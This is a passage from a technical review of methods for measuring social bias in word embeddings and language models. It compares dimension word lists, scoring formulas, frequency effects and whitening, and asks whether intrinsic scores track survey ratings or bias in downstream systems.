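Pair 2 scores every identity 0.07 lower than Pair 1 does, which changes the sign of three of the five scores. Kappa for the two pairs is −0.2, worse than chance, but they agree equally well with the survey. Pair 3 gives every identity the same sign as Pair 1, so kappa is 1, but it puts lawyers and surgeons at the female end, and its scores have no useful relation to the survey.

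A sociologist who wants to know which occupations people see as more feminine could use either Pair 1 or Pair 2. An auditor who looks at whether each score is positive or negative would report that teachers, lawyers and surgeons lean female with one pair and male with the other. Subtracting each column's average from its scores would remove this difference, but zero would then mean "average for this list", and a different list of identities would shift the zero point.

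The effect can be just as large in longer lists. If the scores from two gender pairs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and both sets average zero, 14% of identities have opposite signs on the two pairs. If one set is then shifted by a standard deviation, the share rises to 34%.

Zhang and colleagues reported signs and sizes but not the correlations between gender pairs, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from such shifts. If none of it does, a kappa of 0.45 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.65 between the scores from two pairs. If some of it does, the correlation would be higher. Single pairs probably rank professions somewhat differently, but less so than the changes of sign suggest.

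### Single pairs and longer lists

The two studies also differ in how many dimension words they used at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested one pair at a time, while Joseph and Morgan mostly compared sets of words. (They call their gender baseline, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, the "he/she" baseline, so that one may have been a single pair.)

Averaging across word pairs makes a large difference. The difference vectors of the ten gender pairs have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another. That is well above the average of 0.00 that Zhang and colleagues found for random words, but the pairs can still differ considerably. For instance, "gal" and "guy" are more casual than "she" and "he", and "Mary" and "John" carry associations with particular people.

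Now suppose two researchers each average ten different gender pairs. If all the difference vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with one another, the cosine between the two averages is

0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.91

The numerator is the dot product of the two averages, and the denominator is the squared length of each. Averaging largely cancels the peculiarities of individual pairs, so the two researchers measure almost the same direction. With five pairs each, the cosine would be 0.83.

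Du and colleagues also found that 23 gender pairs were mostly consistent, using a statistic that ignores uniform shifts. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (*Sociological Methodology*, 2026) has since proposed a way to measure the reliability of a list of dimension words.

However, averaging can't correct a flaw that most of the words share. If half the words for women are also words for mothers, adding more like them will not help.

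### Where researchers get their lists

To find out how researchers choose such words, *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Some lists mark the ends of a dimension, and others contain the words to be measured.

Seven of the papers used words from the texts under study, and seven re-used lists from earlier bias research. Six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five used hand-picked words. A few used dictionaries, crowd workers or population statistics. Some papers used several sources. Antoniak and Mimno could not always work out why a paper used the words it did.

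Some of the lists partly assume what a study is supposed to find out. A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so it will tend to be close to words for women whatever the text says about housework. One set of lists for race contrasts "slave", "musician", "runner", "criminal" and "homeless" with words such as "manager", "executive" and "farmer". If "thug" were close to the Black end of that scale, that could simply be because it resembles "criminal".

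Other lists hardly define a dimension at all. Garg and colleagues' lists of Black and White surnames each contain twenty names, and nineteen of them are the same. In any formula that averages the words at each end, the shared names cancel out:

Ā − B̄ = (Howard − Nelson) / 20

A researcher who used these lists would measure how far a word leans towards "Howard" or "Nelson". Garg and colleagues knew about the problem and noted that US census surname data do not separate some racial groups.

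### One question, six lists of women's words

Antoniak and Mimno imagine a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than another. They trained word2vec models on 197,000 Goodreads reviews of romance novels and 136,000 of history books and biographies. They then measured how close six published lists of female words were to the average of Caliskan and colleagues' unpleasant words.

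The six lists gave similar results for romance but widely varying results for history and biography. With some lists, the scholar would see a clear difference between the genres, and with others the scholar would see no significant difference.

This overstates how much reasonable lists disagree, because the six lists do not all define the same thing. One begins with "woman", "women" and "she", while another contains roles such as "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman". A third consists of occupations such as "nanny", "librarians" and "hairdresser", and its original label describes them as stereotypes. A scholar would have good reason to reject that list before seeing any results.

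The test also doesn't subtract the similarity to male words, so a general association between people and violence can look like a negative view of women. The unpleasant words include "murder", "death" and "prison", which reviewers of history books are likely to mention in connection with both sexes.

### Pairing and similarity

Formulas that use a principal component also depend on how the researcher pairs the words. Antoniak and Mimno shuffled Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gender pairs, so that "woman" was paired with "his" and "daughter" with "he". The difference between "daughter" and "he" reflects age and family as well as gender.

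In a model of *New York Times* articles, the original gender pairs had one dominant component, with words roughly divided by gender between its two ends. After the pairs were shuffled, no single component dominated, and "son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" were all at the same end. But shuffling a set of social class pairs, such as richest/poorest, produced a component that explained more of the variation than the original pairing did. Shuffling lists of names made no significant difference.

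This can't have had much influence on Joseph and Morgan's results, because five of their seven formulas average the words at each end and so don't depend on how the words are paired. Explained variation is also a different outcome from bias scores and survey agreement. It measures how well one direction summarizes the pairs, and a direction that summarizes them poorly could still place "nurse" correctly.

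Antoniak and Mimno also looked at how similar the two ends of a dimension are. They generated lists, each made up of a random word and its four nearest neighbours, and paired them. The more similar the two lists were, the less variation the first component explained, with a correlation of −0.67 for nouns in a model of Wikipedia articles. One likely reason is that subtracting two similar averages leaves a short vector, in which the peculiarities of individual words have more influence.

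Dissimilarity alone is a poor reason to choose dimension words, though, because good opposites have almost everything in common except the quality a researcher wants to measure. In the Google News model, Zhang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between "woman" and "man" and 0.61 between "she" and "he". Among the artificial lists, one of the best-separated combinations had words such as "similarities" and "parallels" at one end and "murder" and "assault" at the other, which is not a useful scale.

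A year later, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the analysis, writing their own code because the original was not public. Most of the results held, including the large differences between lists of female words and the loss of a clear gender direction after shuffling.

Antoniak and Mimno reported a negative relation between similarity and explained variation, with similar trends in all their texts. Van der Togt and colleagues found this relation again in Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, but in the book reviews it was almost absent or slightly positive.

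### A reversed sign in court decisions

In one applied study, changing the word list reversed the conclusion. For *Sexism in the Judiciary*, Baker Gillis (2021) trained a word2vec model on 6.7 million decisions by US state courts. The test combined eight employment words from Caliskan and colleagues, such as "salary" and "office", with gender words from Garg and colleagues. The score was −0.03, which Baker Gillis interprets as a slight association between employment and men. With only part of the word list, the score became 0.013, an association with women. The paper doesn't specify which words were left out.

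Both scores are very small. Among the 20,000 most common words in the model, gender scores had an average of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so the scores for the full list and the shorter one are both within about a third of a standard deviation of the average. The sign changed, but neither score is large enough to show a clear association. Baker Gillis also concludes that the first score is not significant.

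Baker Gillis then built new lists from the court decisions. A program identified the 250 words most typical of sentences about men and the 250 most typical of sentences about women, and Baker Gillis grouped them by theme. The new employment list scored −0.19 and the new family list 0.22, about 2.5 and 3 standard deviations from the average. None of the words changed sign when the gender pair changed.

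Some of that stability comes from how the words were selected. All the employment words came from the male half of the 500 and all the family words from the female half, so the lists exclude words with weak or mixed associations. The method is useful for finding where language about men and women differs most. But the score of −0.19 covers only employment words already known to be typical of men, so it is weak evidence about employment words in general.

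### Words that change the ranking

A uniform shift can't explain why agreement with the survey fell so far when Joseph and Morgan took the gender words, presumably "male" and "female", from the survey's own slider.

Zhang and colleagues had trouble with the same two words. They tested the ten gender pairs on 26 animal names, such as "hen" and "rooster", half of them female and half male. They also used 58 words for traits from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1970s list of qualities that people considered desirable in men or in women. "Assertive" is one of the masculine traits and "compassionate" one of the feminine ones. The table shows kappa between the expected gender and the sign of the WEAT-style association for four of the pairs:

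| Gender pair | Animals | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| she/he | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| woman/man | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| mother/father | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| female/male | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Because half the animals are female, a kappa of 0.54 means she/he gave the correct sign for 20 of the 26 names. Female/male was correct for only 14, compared with the 13 expected from guessing.

Mother/father did worse than she/he on animals but better on traits. That pair may partly measure how parental or caring a word is, which would help with "compassionate" but not with "rooster". If so, changing the pair also changed what the scale measures.

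This test relies on whether each score is positive or negative, so shifts in the zero point could account for some of the errors. A fairer version would check whether "hen" scores as more female than "rooster", wherever zero lies. Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Joseph and Morgan don't explain why the survey's gender words failed, and they describe choosing dimension words as "a mix of art and science". Writers may use "male" and "female" mainly when someone's gender is unexpected, as in "male nurse". Since RIPA roughly compares how likely a word is to appear near each dimension word, this habit would move "nurse" towards the male end. The most strongly stereotyped occupations would move furthest in the wrong direction, which someone could check with Joseph and Morgan's public data.

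Whatever its cause, the failure means that "limited effect" holds only for the better word sets, so a researcher needs a way to identify them.

Neu, Dillon and Erk avoid choosing dimension words by calculating a dimension from human ratings. They used this method to study the grammar of verbs, but it could in principle work for identities too. It requires people to rate some of the words first, and researchers can no longer collect ratings from the readers of a 1930s newspaper.

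## When does the formula change the answer?

Switching formulas can change a word's bias score or reverse its sign, and some formulas also rank words differently. The strongest evidence against Joseph and Morgan's claim comes from Du and colleagues, who found that three common formulas generally failed to agree. Much of that disagreement would not affect a correlation with a survey, but the seven formulas Joseph and Morgan tested did not include several that could affect it.

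### Three formulas that fail to agree

Du and colleagues trained word2vec and GloVe on three bodies of text: Wikipedia articles, a Reddit forum about science and another about history. They trained each combination 32 times with different random starting numbers, producing 192 embedding models. They then scored words using 23 gender pairs and three formulas: the WEAT-style association, RIPA and the neighbour count.

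Scores were mostly consistent when the random numbers or the gender pair changed, but not when the formula changed. The measure of consistency between formulas was an intraclass correlation:

ICC = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E)

The scores can be arranged in a table with one column for each of the k formulas. R measures how much the rows differ, and E measures the variation left after the row and column averages are removed. The ICC is 1 if the columns rise and fall together by the same amounts, and values below 0.5 are considered poor by a common guideline.

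The ICC for a word such as "nurse" comes from a table with 23 rows, one for each gender pair. It measures whether the formulas agree about which pairs make "nurse" look most female, not whether they agree that "nurse" looks more female than "surgeon". Du and colleagues also calculated an ICC for each gender pair, with words as the rows, which is closer to what a survey comparison tests. Most of those values were also low.

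Yet the same paper reports high Pearson correlations between the formulas: 0.92 for the WEAT-style association and RIPA, 0.90 for the WEAT-style association and the neighbour count, and 0.84 for RIPA and the neighbour count. It doesn't specify which scores it correlated, but the correlations are probably across words.

One likely reason for the gap is that a Pearson correlation ignores differences in scale, whereas this ICC does not. For two formulas whose scores have a correlation r and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

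ICC = 2r s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)

If two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9, their ICC is 0.9 when they are equally spread out, but only 0.54 when one is spread three times as widely as the other. RIPA scores depend on the length of a word's vector, so they can easily be several times larger than differences between cosines. Du and colleagues write that formulas should agree in "normalised magnitude", but don't describe how they put the scores on a common scale.

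The ICCs for single words can also be low because the formulas scale scores differently. When all vectors have length 1, the WEAT-style association equals RIPA multiplied by the length of the difference between the vectors of the two dimension words. For a given gender pair, that length is the same for every word scored, but it varies between pairs. Based on the cosines that Zhang and colleagues found in the Google News model, it would be 0.88 for she/he and 0.68 for woman/man. Suppose a word has a RIPA of 0.18 with she/he and 0.20 with woman/man. Its WEAT-style scores are then 0.16 and 0.14, so the pair with the higher RIPA has the lower WEAT-style score. But with either pair, both formulas rank all the words in the same order.

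Two formulas whose scores correlate at 0.92 can still differ widely in how well they agree with a survey. If one has a correlation of 0.50 with the survey, the other could have any correlation from 0.12 to 0.80. The second correlation would be 0.46 if the differences between the formulas were unrelated to the survey ratings. Joseph and Morgan found that the formula had only a marginal effect, which suggests that the differences between the formulas they tested were mostly unrelated to the ratings.

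Du and colleagues also examined what predicts how well the formulas agree on a word. The embedding algorithm explained 43% of the variance in the words' ICCs, compared with 3% for the training text and 6% for properties of the word, such as its frequency. The 43% refers to variation in agreement between formulas, not in the bias scores, and it is a rough estimate because the study used only two algorithms. Still, the result suggests that formulas may be interchangeable in one kind of model but not in another. Joseph and Morgan's regression, however, assumes that a formula has the same effect in every model, and eight of their twelve models were GloVe.

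### Word frequency

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the WEAT implicitly requires the dimension words at its two ends to be equally common. They call a word unbiased if its vector has the same dot product with both dimension words. Under their assumptions, this means the word is as likely to appear near one as near the other. But the WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides each dot product by the length of the dimension word's vector, and that length depends on how common the dimension word is.

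Suppose an unbiased word has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 1.2 with both dimension words, whose vectors have lengths 3 and 2.4. The cosines are 0.20 and 0.25, so the word seems to lean towards the second. (The proof overlooks one exception. If both dot products are zero, both cosines are zero too, whatever the frequencies.)

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect this to cause little trouble for gender, because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most texts. They worry more about sets such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

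The size of the error depends on how similar a word is to the dimension words in general. In the example, a word with half the dot product would have cosines of 0.10 and 0.125, which halves the error. If identities are all about equally similar to gendered words, their scores shift by about the same amount. This can change the signs of the scores but barely affects their correlation with a survey. The order is more likely to change in a list that includes both "mother" and "senator", because they differ in how similar they are to gendered words.

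A word's frequency also affects its score. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that word2vec and GloVe tended to give common words male scores, and that GloVe also tended to give rare words female scores. The pattern persisted after they randomly shuffled the words of the text, which destroys any real association with gender, so it must come from the way the scores are produced.

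By comparison, a measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI) showed no clear dependence on word frequency, although its scores leaned slightly male throughout. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two words appear together to how often they would by chance.

An effect of this kind can change the order of identities, because rare and common occupations shift by different amounts. It resembles what van Loon and colleagues found with Black and White names. Joseph and Morgan kept only fairly common identities in their survey, which probably limited the effect there. A study of rare occupations or historical terms would be more vulnerable to it.

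### Is a door more masculine than a curtain?

To show how easily someone could manipulate a WEAT, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain" using three pairs of dimension words. A positive difference means that "door" leans further than "curtain" towards the first word of the pair:

| Dimension words | Difference | Effect size | p-value | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
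| masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | door is more male |
| girlish / boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| woman / man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | door is more female |

With one target word on each side, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two words' scores, so the effect size can only be 2 or −2. A difference of 0.021 therefore produces as large an effect size as a difference of 0.071.

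The p-values are also uninformative, because with two target words they can only be 0 or 0.5, depending on the sign of the difference. The "inconclusive" result comes from listing "girlish" first. With "boyish" first, the difference would be 0.042, the effect size 2 and the p-value 0. The first two pairs therefore both give "door" as more male, and only woman/man gives the opposite result.

This reversal comes from the choice of words. If all the vectors had length 1, RIPA would put "door" and "curtain" in the same order as the WEAT for each of the three pairs, so it would reverse too. Keeping the original lengths doesn't prevent reversals. Zhang and colleagues found that RIPA changed sign about as often as the WEAT-style association when the gender pair changed. "Masculine" and "man" may also capture different things, because a door can have a masculine style without having much to do with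 men.

The formula makes tiny differences look large and certain. RIPA has no effect size or p-value, so it would at least show how small the differences are. Using more target words also helps, because the effect size can then take values other than 2 and −2.

### Shared neighbours or direct co-occurrence

Two words can have similar vectors because they often appear together, or because they appear near the same other words. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the second kind of similarity explains why word2vec exaggerates some gender associations. They calculated each word's expected RIPA from how often it appears near gendered words in Wikipedia, and compared it with the word's RIPA in the embedding. For "nurse", the expected value was −0.190 and the actual value was −1.047. For 68 words with gender stereotypes, the average size of the association was 0.450 in the embedding, compared with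 an expected 0.253. For 200 neutral words, it was 0.119, close to the expected 0.125.

In *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*, Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) argue that shared neighbours make bias measures less accurate. In their Wikipedia model, the words that did most to make "nurse" look female included "midwife", "matron" and "Filipina", all of which carry meanings besides gender. Those that made "CEO" look male included "billionaire" and "banker".

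Their alternative uses only a word's direct associations with the dimension words. For "nurse", it averages how strongly the word co-occurs with each female word and subtracts the same average for male words. They estimate these associations from the two vectors that word2vec and GloVe learn for every word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words. Combining the first vector of "nurse" with the second vector of "she" approximates how strongly the two words co-occur.

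They compared both kinds of measure with the share of women in US occupations, using labour statistics for 40 occupations and census data for 96. The table shows Pearson correlations, with the WEAT-style association as the cosine measure:

| Vectors | Labour: cosine | Labour: co-occurrence | Census: cosine | Census: co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI table | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| PMI table, negative values set to 0 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
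| GloVe | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| word2vec | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Changing the formula raised the correlation by up to 0.43 for the plain PMI table, more than the largest effect of the embedding model in Joseph and Morgan's regression. The gain was at most 0.05 for word2vec. Rekabsaz and colleagues describe their measure as consistently better, but the cosine measure did better for GloVe on the labour statistics. With only 40 occupations, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The benchmark also measures who does a job rather than what people believe about it.

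Switching from cosine similarity to direct co-occurrence may change part of what is measured. Direct co-occurrence measures whether writers mention women when they mention nurses, while cosine similarity measures whether they write about nurses and women in similar ways. The two can differ. For example, the phrase "male nurse" pairs "nurse" with a word for men, even if writers otherwise write about nurses much as they write about women.

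### What cosine-based scores can miss

*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* proposes two requirements for a bias score. The highest and lowest possible scores shouldn't depend on the words that define the dimension, and the score should be zero only if every word is equally similar to both ends.

The WEAT-style association meets the second requirement but not the first, because its maximum is the distance between the average vectors at the two ends. The paper reports distances from 0.198 to 5.206 across ten language models. But two averages of vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so these figures don't match the paper's own definition, and the true range may be narrower.

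The WEAT effect size has the opposite problem. It always lies between −2 and 2, but it can be zero even when every word is biased. If each target set consists of one word that scores 0.1 and one that scores −0.1, the two sets have equal averages and the effect size is 0.

The effect size can also fall when bias grows. Suppose one set scores 0.1 and 0.1, and the other −0.1 and −0.1, which gives an effect size of 2. If one of the negative scores becomes −0.5, the gap between the sets doubles, but the effect size drops to 1.63 because the standard deviation more than doubles. The paper reports a case like this in the language model DistilBERT, where the effect size was lower for a selection of job titles that separated male and female stereotypes more clearly.

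*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, an earlier paper by the same group, gives a more dramatic example. It reports an effect size of 1.73 when comparing "footballer" and "bishop" with "hairdresser" and "sociologist", and −0.09 after replacing "sociologist" with the more stereotyped "nurse". The second figure can't be right if, as the example implies, "footballer" and "bishop" both score as more male than "hairdresser" and "nurse", because the effect size would then be at least 1 with two words on each side.

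These problems matter for anyone who uses effect sizes to compare models or check a repair. They don't affect survey agreement, which uses a separate score for each identity. Even the earlier paper's proposed replacement scores individual words by projecting them onto the mean difference, so it ranks them in the same order as the WEAT-style association.

A direction from principal component analysis is more likely to change the order. In the language model BERT, *Semantic Properties* found that two unusual pairs out of 25 largely determined the first component, which had little in common with the other 23 pairs. As an extreme example, if two pairs have differences (2, 4) and (2, −4), their mean is (2, 0), but their principal component points along (0, 1), at right angles to it. A word at (1, 0) then scores 1 on the mean direction and 0 on the principal component. The example is extreme because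 the two differences have a cosine of −0.6, whereas the gender pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested had an average cosine of 0.5.

### Vectors that crowd together

Cosine similarity works poorly when most vectors point in nearly the same direction. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors in seven models. It was 0.06 in word2vec and 0.19 in GloVe, but 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2.

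Their correction is whitening, which centres the vectors and makes them vary equally in every direction. This can change how words rank. Suppose two-number vectors average zero and vary twice as much in the first number as in the second. Words at (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have a cosine of 0.707 with a dimension that points along (1, 1). Whitening halves the first number in every vector, including the dimension's, and the cosines become 0.447 and 0.894.

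Ono and colleagues ran Caliskan and colleagues' ten tests on all seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 12 stopped being statistically significant and 10 became significant. In GPT-2, the effect size for the test of whether musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons went from −0.87, which would mean that weapons are more pleasant, to 1.05.

The results changed less in the models most like those that Joseph and Morgan used. One of the ten results changed significance in GloVe, and three did in word2vec. Some of the changes were still large. In GloVe, the score on one of the tests of European American and African American names fell from 0.95 to 0.24.

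Whether the whitened result is more accurate depends on the model. Ono and colleagues compared cosine similarities with people's ratings of how related or similar two words are. On one set of word pairs, whitening raised the rank correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 in GPT-2, so the original cosines clearly matched the ratings poorly. In word2vec, whitening lowered the correlation slightly on the same set and raised it slightly on another. In Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline's comparison with survey ratings, whitening reduced agreement. A result that changes after whitening is therefore worth investigating, but the change doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

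### Dimensions with unequal ends

Subtracting one end of a dimension from the other may not treat both ends equally. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) tested this by building Black–white dimensions from African and European names in three models and measuring where 180 supposedly neutral everyday words fell on them.

In a model trained on Wikipedia and news, at least 99% of these words fell on the white side. The other two models, trained on Google News and on South African news, leaned the same way but much more weakly. According to the study, this suggests that the texts treat whiteness as the norm. Word frequency accounted for some of the variation in scores, but less than 17%. It is also uncertain whether the words are neutral, because the five people who rated them hardly agreed.

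A uniform lean towards white names would mislead an auditor who relies on signs, but it wouldn't change a correlation with a survey.

The study's second finding could affect the correlation. The study compared each word's score on the full dimension with the word's similarity to each end alone. In 87% of the comparisons, the full score mainly reflected similarity to the end where similarities varied more, usually the Black end in the Google News model and the white end in the South African one.

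This follows largely from subtraction. Suppose similarities to Black names have a standard deviation of 0.10, similarities to white names have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two correlate at 0.5. The difference between them then correlates at 0.87 with similarity to Black names and at 0 with similarity to white names. The scale would in effect measure only similarity to Black names, even though it seems to compare two groups. Dividing each set of similarities by its standard deviation before subtracting would give both sets equal weight and could change the order of the identities. *Whose Centre Holds?* doesn't test whether this would bring the scores closer to what people believe.

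### The conditions for different answers

Whether a change of formula matters depends on the vectors and words, and on whether the researcher needs the scores themselves or only their order:

| Condition | Choice of formula that matters | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension words differ in frequency | cosine or dot product | signs, and sometimes order |
| Identities differ in frequency | cosine or PMI | signs and order |
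| Word pairs point in different directions | mean difference or principal component | order |
| Vectors crowd together | with or without whitening | effect sizes, signs and order |
| One end varies more than the other | with or without equal weighting of the ends | order |
| Target sets are very small | WEAT effect size or raw difference | apparent strength of the bias |

Most of these conditions are weak when the identities are common, the gender words are balanced and the vectors are ordinary word2vec or GloVe ones, which fits the marginal effect Joseph and Morgan found. Race is a harder case, because names differ in frequency and the two ends may be unequal. Co-occurrence measures and formulas that weight both ends equally are the most likely to make a difference there, but no published study appears to have compared either kind with survey ratings of identities.

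## Does the pattern hold for applications and for newer language models?

A bias score taken from word vectors can predict how a system built on those vectors behaves, at least on one task and when the score uses the same words as the test of the system. In that case, changing the words made a bigger difference than changing the formula, as Joseph and Morgan's claim would suggest. The claim fits newer language models less well, because measuring bias in them also requires choosing sentences, prompts and which vector to use, and these choices can change the result considerably.

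### From word vectors to systems

Researchers working to remove bias from embeddings long assumed that a lower bias score would make the systems that use them fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it on two tasks in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). One was coreference resolution, working out who a pronoun refers to. A biased system makes more mistakes when the answer goes against a stereotype, such as when "she" refers to a farmer. The other was hate speech detection in English and Spanish, where a biased system does better on tweets aimed at one group than on those aimed at another.

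They compared the WEAT effect size with gaps in precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds). To get enough data points, they made embeddings both more and less biased than the originals. One method removed sentences from the training text. Removing some like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and removing some like "He was a talented housekeeper" strengthens it. The other method moved the trained vectors of words such as "she" and "housekeeper" further apart or closer together. They then trained a system on each version of the embeddings.

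In English coreference, the WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps for word2vec vectors but no significant correlation for fastText vectors. In English hate speech detection, its correlation with the recall gap was positive for embeddings altered after training and negative for those trained on altered text, so there was no relationship overall. The Spanish results showed no general positive correlation either, for bias against women or migrants.

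The choice of embedding algorithm also affected the systems themselves. Before any adjustment, hate speech detectors built on fastText had a precision 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for those targeting women. Detectors built on word2vec had a precision 4 points lower for tweets targeting men.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise engineers to test applications directly, though they consider the WEAT useful for studying human texts. Their results are compatible with Joseph and Morgan's, since an embedding can match people's beliefs about nurses without determining how a hate speech detector classifies a tweet.

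### Matching the words

The WEAT and the applications often measured different biases. For example, one of the WEAT's word lists contrasts mathematics with the arts, while the coreference test is about occupations. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English comparison with words taken from the application tests. For coreference, they used the test's stereotypically male and female jobs, with "he" and "him" at one end of the dimension and "she" and "her" at the other. For hate speech, they used words typical of hateful and harmless tweets, and of tweets about or by each group. They also added a test of racial bias.

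They also tried a second formula, relative negative sentiment bias. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of dimension words apart, then compared its average output for the two sets of target words.

The table shows rank correlations between bias scores and performance gaps across 45 versions of the embeddings. Each range covers word2vec and fastText, and gaps in precision, recall and a combination of the two:

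| Application | WEAT, matched words | Classifier, matched words | WEAT, standard words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.26 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.29 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, switching from the standard words to matched ones raised the correlation by 0.73 to 1.11, while switching from the classifier to the WEAT raised it by only 0.24 to 0.31. As Joseph and Morgan would predict, the choice of words mattered more than the choice of formula, but the formula still had a considerable effect. The classifier was at a disadvantage here because it had only four pronouns to learn from.

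But Katô and Miyao used the matched words both to measure bias and, with their close neighbours, to make the embeddings more or less biased. In the matched condition, they moved job words towards or away from gendered words, which changes both the WEAT score and the coreference system's behaviour. In the other condition, they mostly moved words for subjects like mathematics and art, which may have had little effect on how the system handles jobs. Some of the improvement could come from this difference. Scoring the same 45 embeddings with both word lists would separate the effect of the measurement from the effect of moving different words.

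For hate speech, matching the words was not enough, so a mismatch in what was measured can't fully explain the earlier result. Katô and Miyao suggest the tasks differ in kind. The coreference test checks which job a system links to a pronoun, much as the WEAT does, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

The hate speech results still contain a faint signal. If the detector picks up associations between groups and hateful words, the correlations for precision and recall should have opposite signs, and the signs for gender should be the reverse of those for race. With matched words, all eight WEAT correlations had the expected sign. But they were weak, and they aren't independent, because changes that raise precision often lower recall.

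Despite the strong coreference correlations, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still produced a performance gap of about 0.1. The score was therefore better for ranking embeddings than for certifying one as fair.

Both of these studies used only static vectors, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence.

### When the vector depends on the sentence

BERT, released in 2018, and later language models give a word a new vector each time it appears. "Nurse" has one vector in "This is the nurse" and another in "The nurse is here", so researchers who want to use the WEAT have to choose a sentence template. They usually use a "bleached" template, which is supposed to add no meaning of its own. They must also choose which vector to extract, because BERT produces one for every piece of the text, plus one at the start that is often used to represent the whole sentence.

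Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, tested these choices in BERT. They drew 20 random subsets of stereotypically male and female professions, scored each subset with 11 templates, and checked whether the same subsets came out as most biased with each template. The scores from "There is the …" and "The … is there", which contain the same words, had a correlation of −0.07 when they used the whole-sentence vector and 0.86 when they used the vector of the profession itself. Across six ways of extracting a vector, the correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.90.

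These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. All the subsets came from the same lists of professions, so they may have differed little in actual bias, and a narrow range lowers correlations. Delobelle and colleagues say the choice of words also affects bias scores, but they used the subsets to compare templates and vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the words matter more or less than the templates and vectors.

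They then compared measures of bias inside five language models with the models' performance on applications. For the task of predicting people's occupations from their biographies, the correlations ranged from −0.80 to 0.47. With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so these correlations are weak evidence either way.

A more recent test comes closer to Joseph and Morgan's, because it compares vectors with human ratings. When a language model splits a word into pieces, such as "home" and "maker", each piece has its own vector. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, built a pleasantness dimension from Caliskan and colleagues' pleasant and unpleasant words. They then projected other words onto it and compared the scores with people's ratings. The table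 shows the correlations for three ways of representing a word:

| Model | First piece | Average of pieces | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The last piece probably works best because these models read from left to right, so only its vector can reflect the whole word. Choosing the first piece lowers the correlation by up to 0.50, even when the dimension, the dimension words and the formula stay the same. By comparison, the largest effect of the embedding model in Joseph and Morgan's regression was 0.35. Researchers can avoid the loss by checking against ratings first, as this team did, but the result shows that a purely technical choice can matter a great deal in language models. The rated words were general vocabulary rather than identities, and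 the study covered only one dimension.

### The data and the score

Researchers often publish a bias test as a dataset and a rule for scoring it. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) point out in *Choose Your Lenses* that the two can be separated, and they varied each one.

One experiment kept the scoring rule the same and changed the data. The rule measures how easily gender can be extracted from a model's internal vectors. The score was clearly related to bias in the model's predictions when it was calculated on the same biographies as the occupation task (r² = 0.567), but the relationship disappeared when it was calculated on the sentences from the coreference test (r² = 0.025). Katô and Miyao found a similar pattern with static vectors, but this experiment is better evidence that a score has to use material similar to the application's, because the models were the same in both conditions.

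The other experiment kept the model and changed the mix of people in the test data. Over 90% of the nurses in the biographies are women, for instance. Orgad and Belinkov evened out the numbers of men and women in every profession, either by repeating some biographies or by dropping some. The table shows three of their nine measures, each added up across categories, where a higher number means more bias:

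| Measure | Original data | Some biographies repeated | Some biographies dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall gap | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Precision gap | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Sufficiency gap | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

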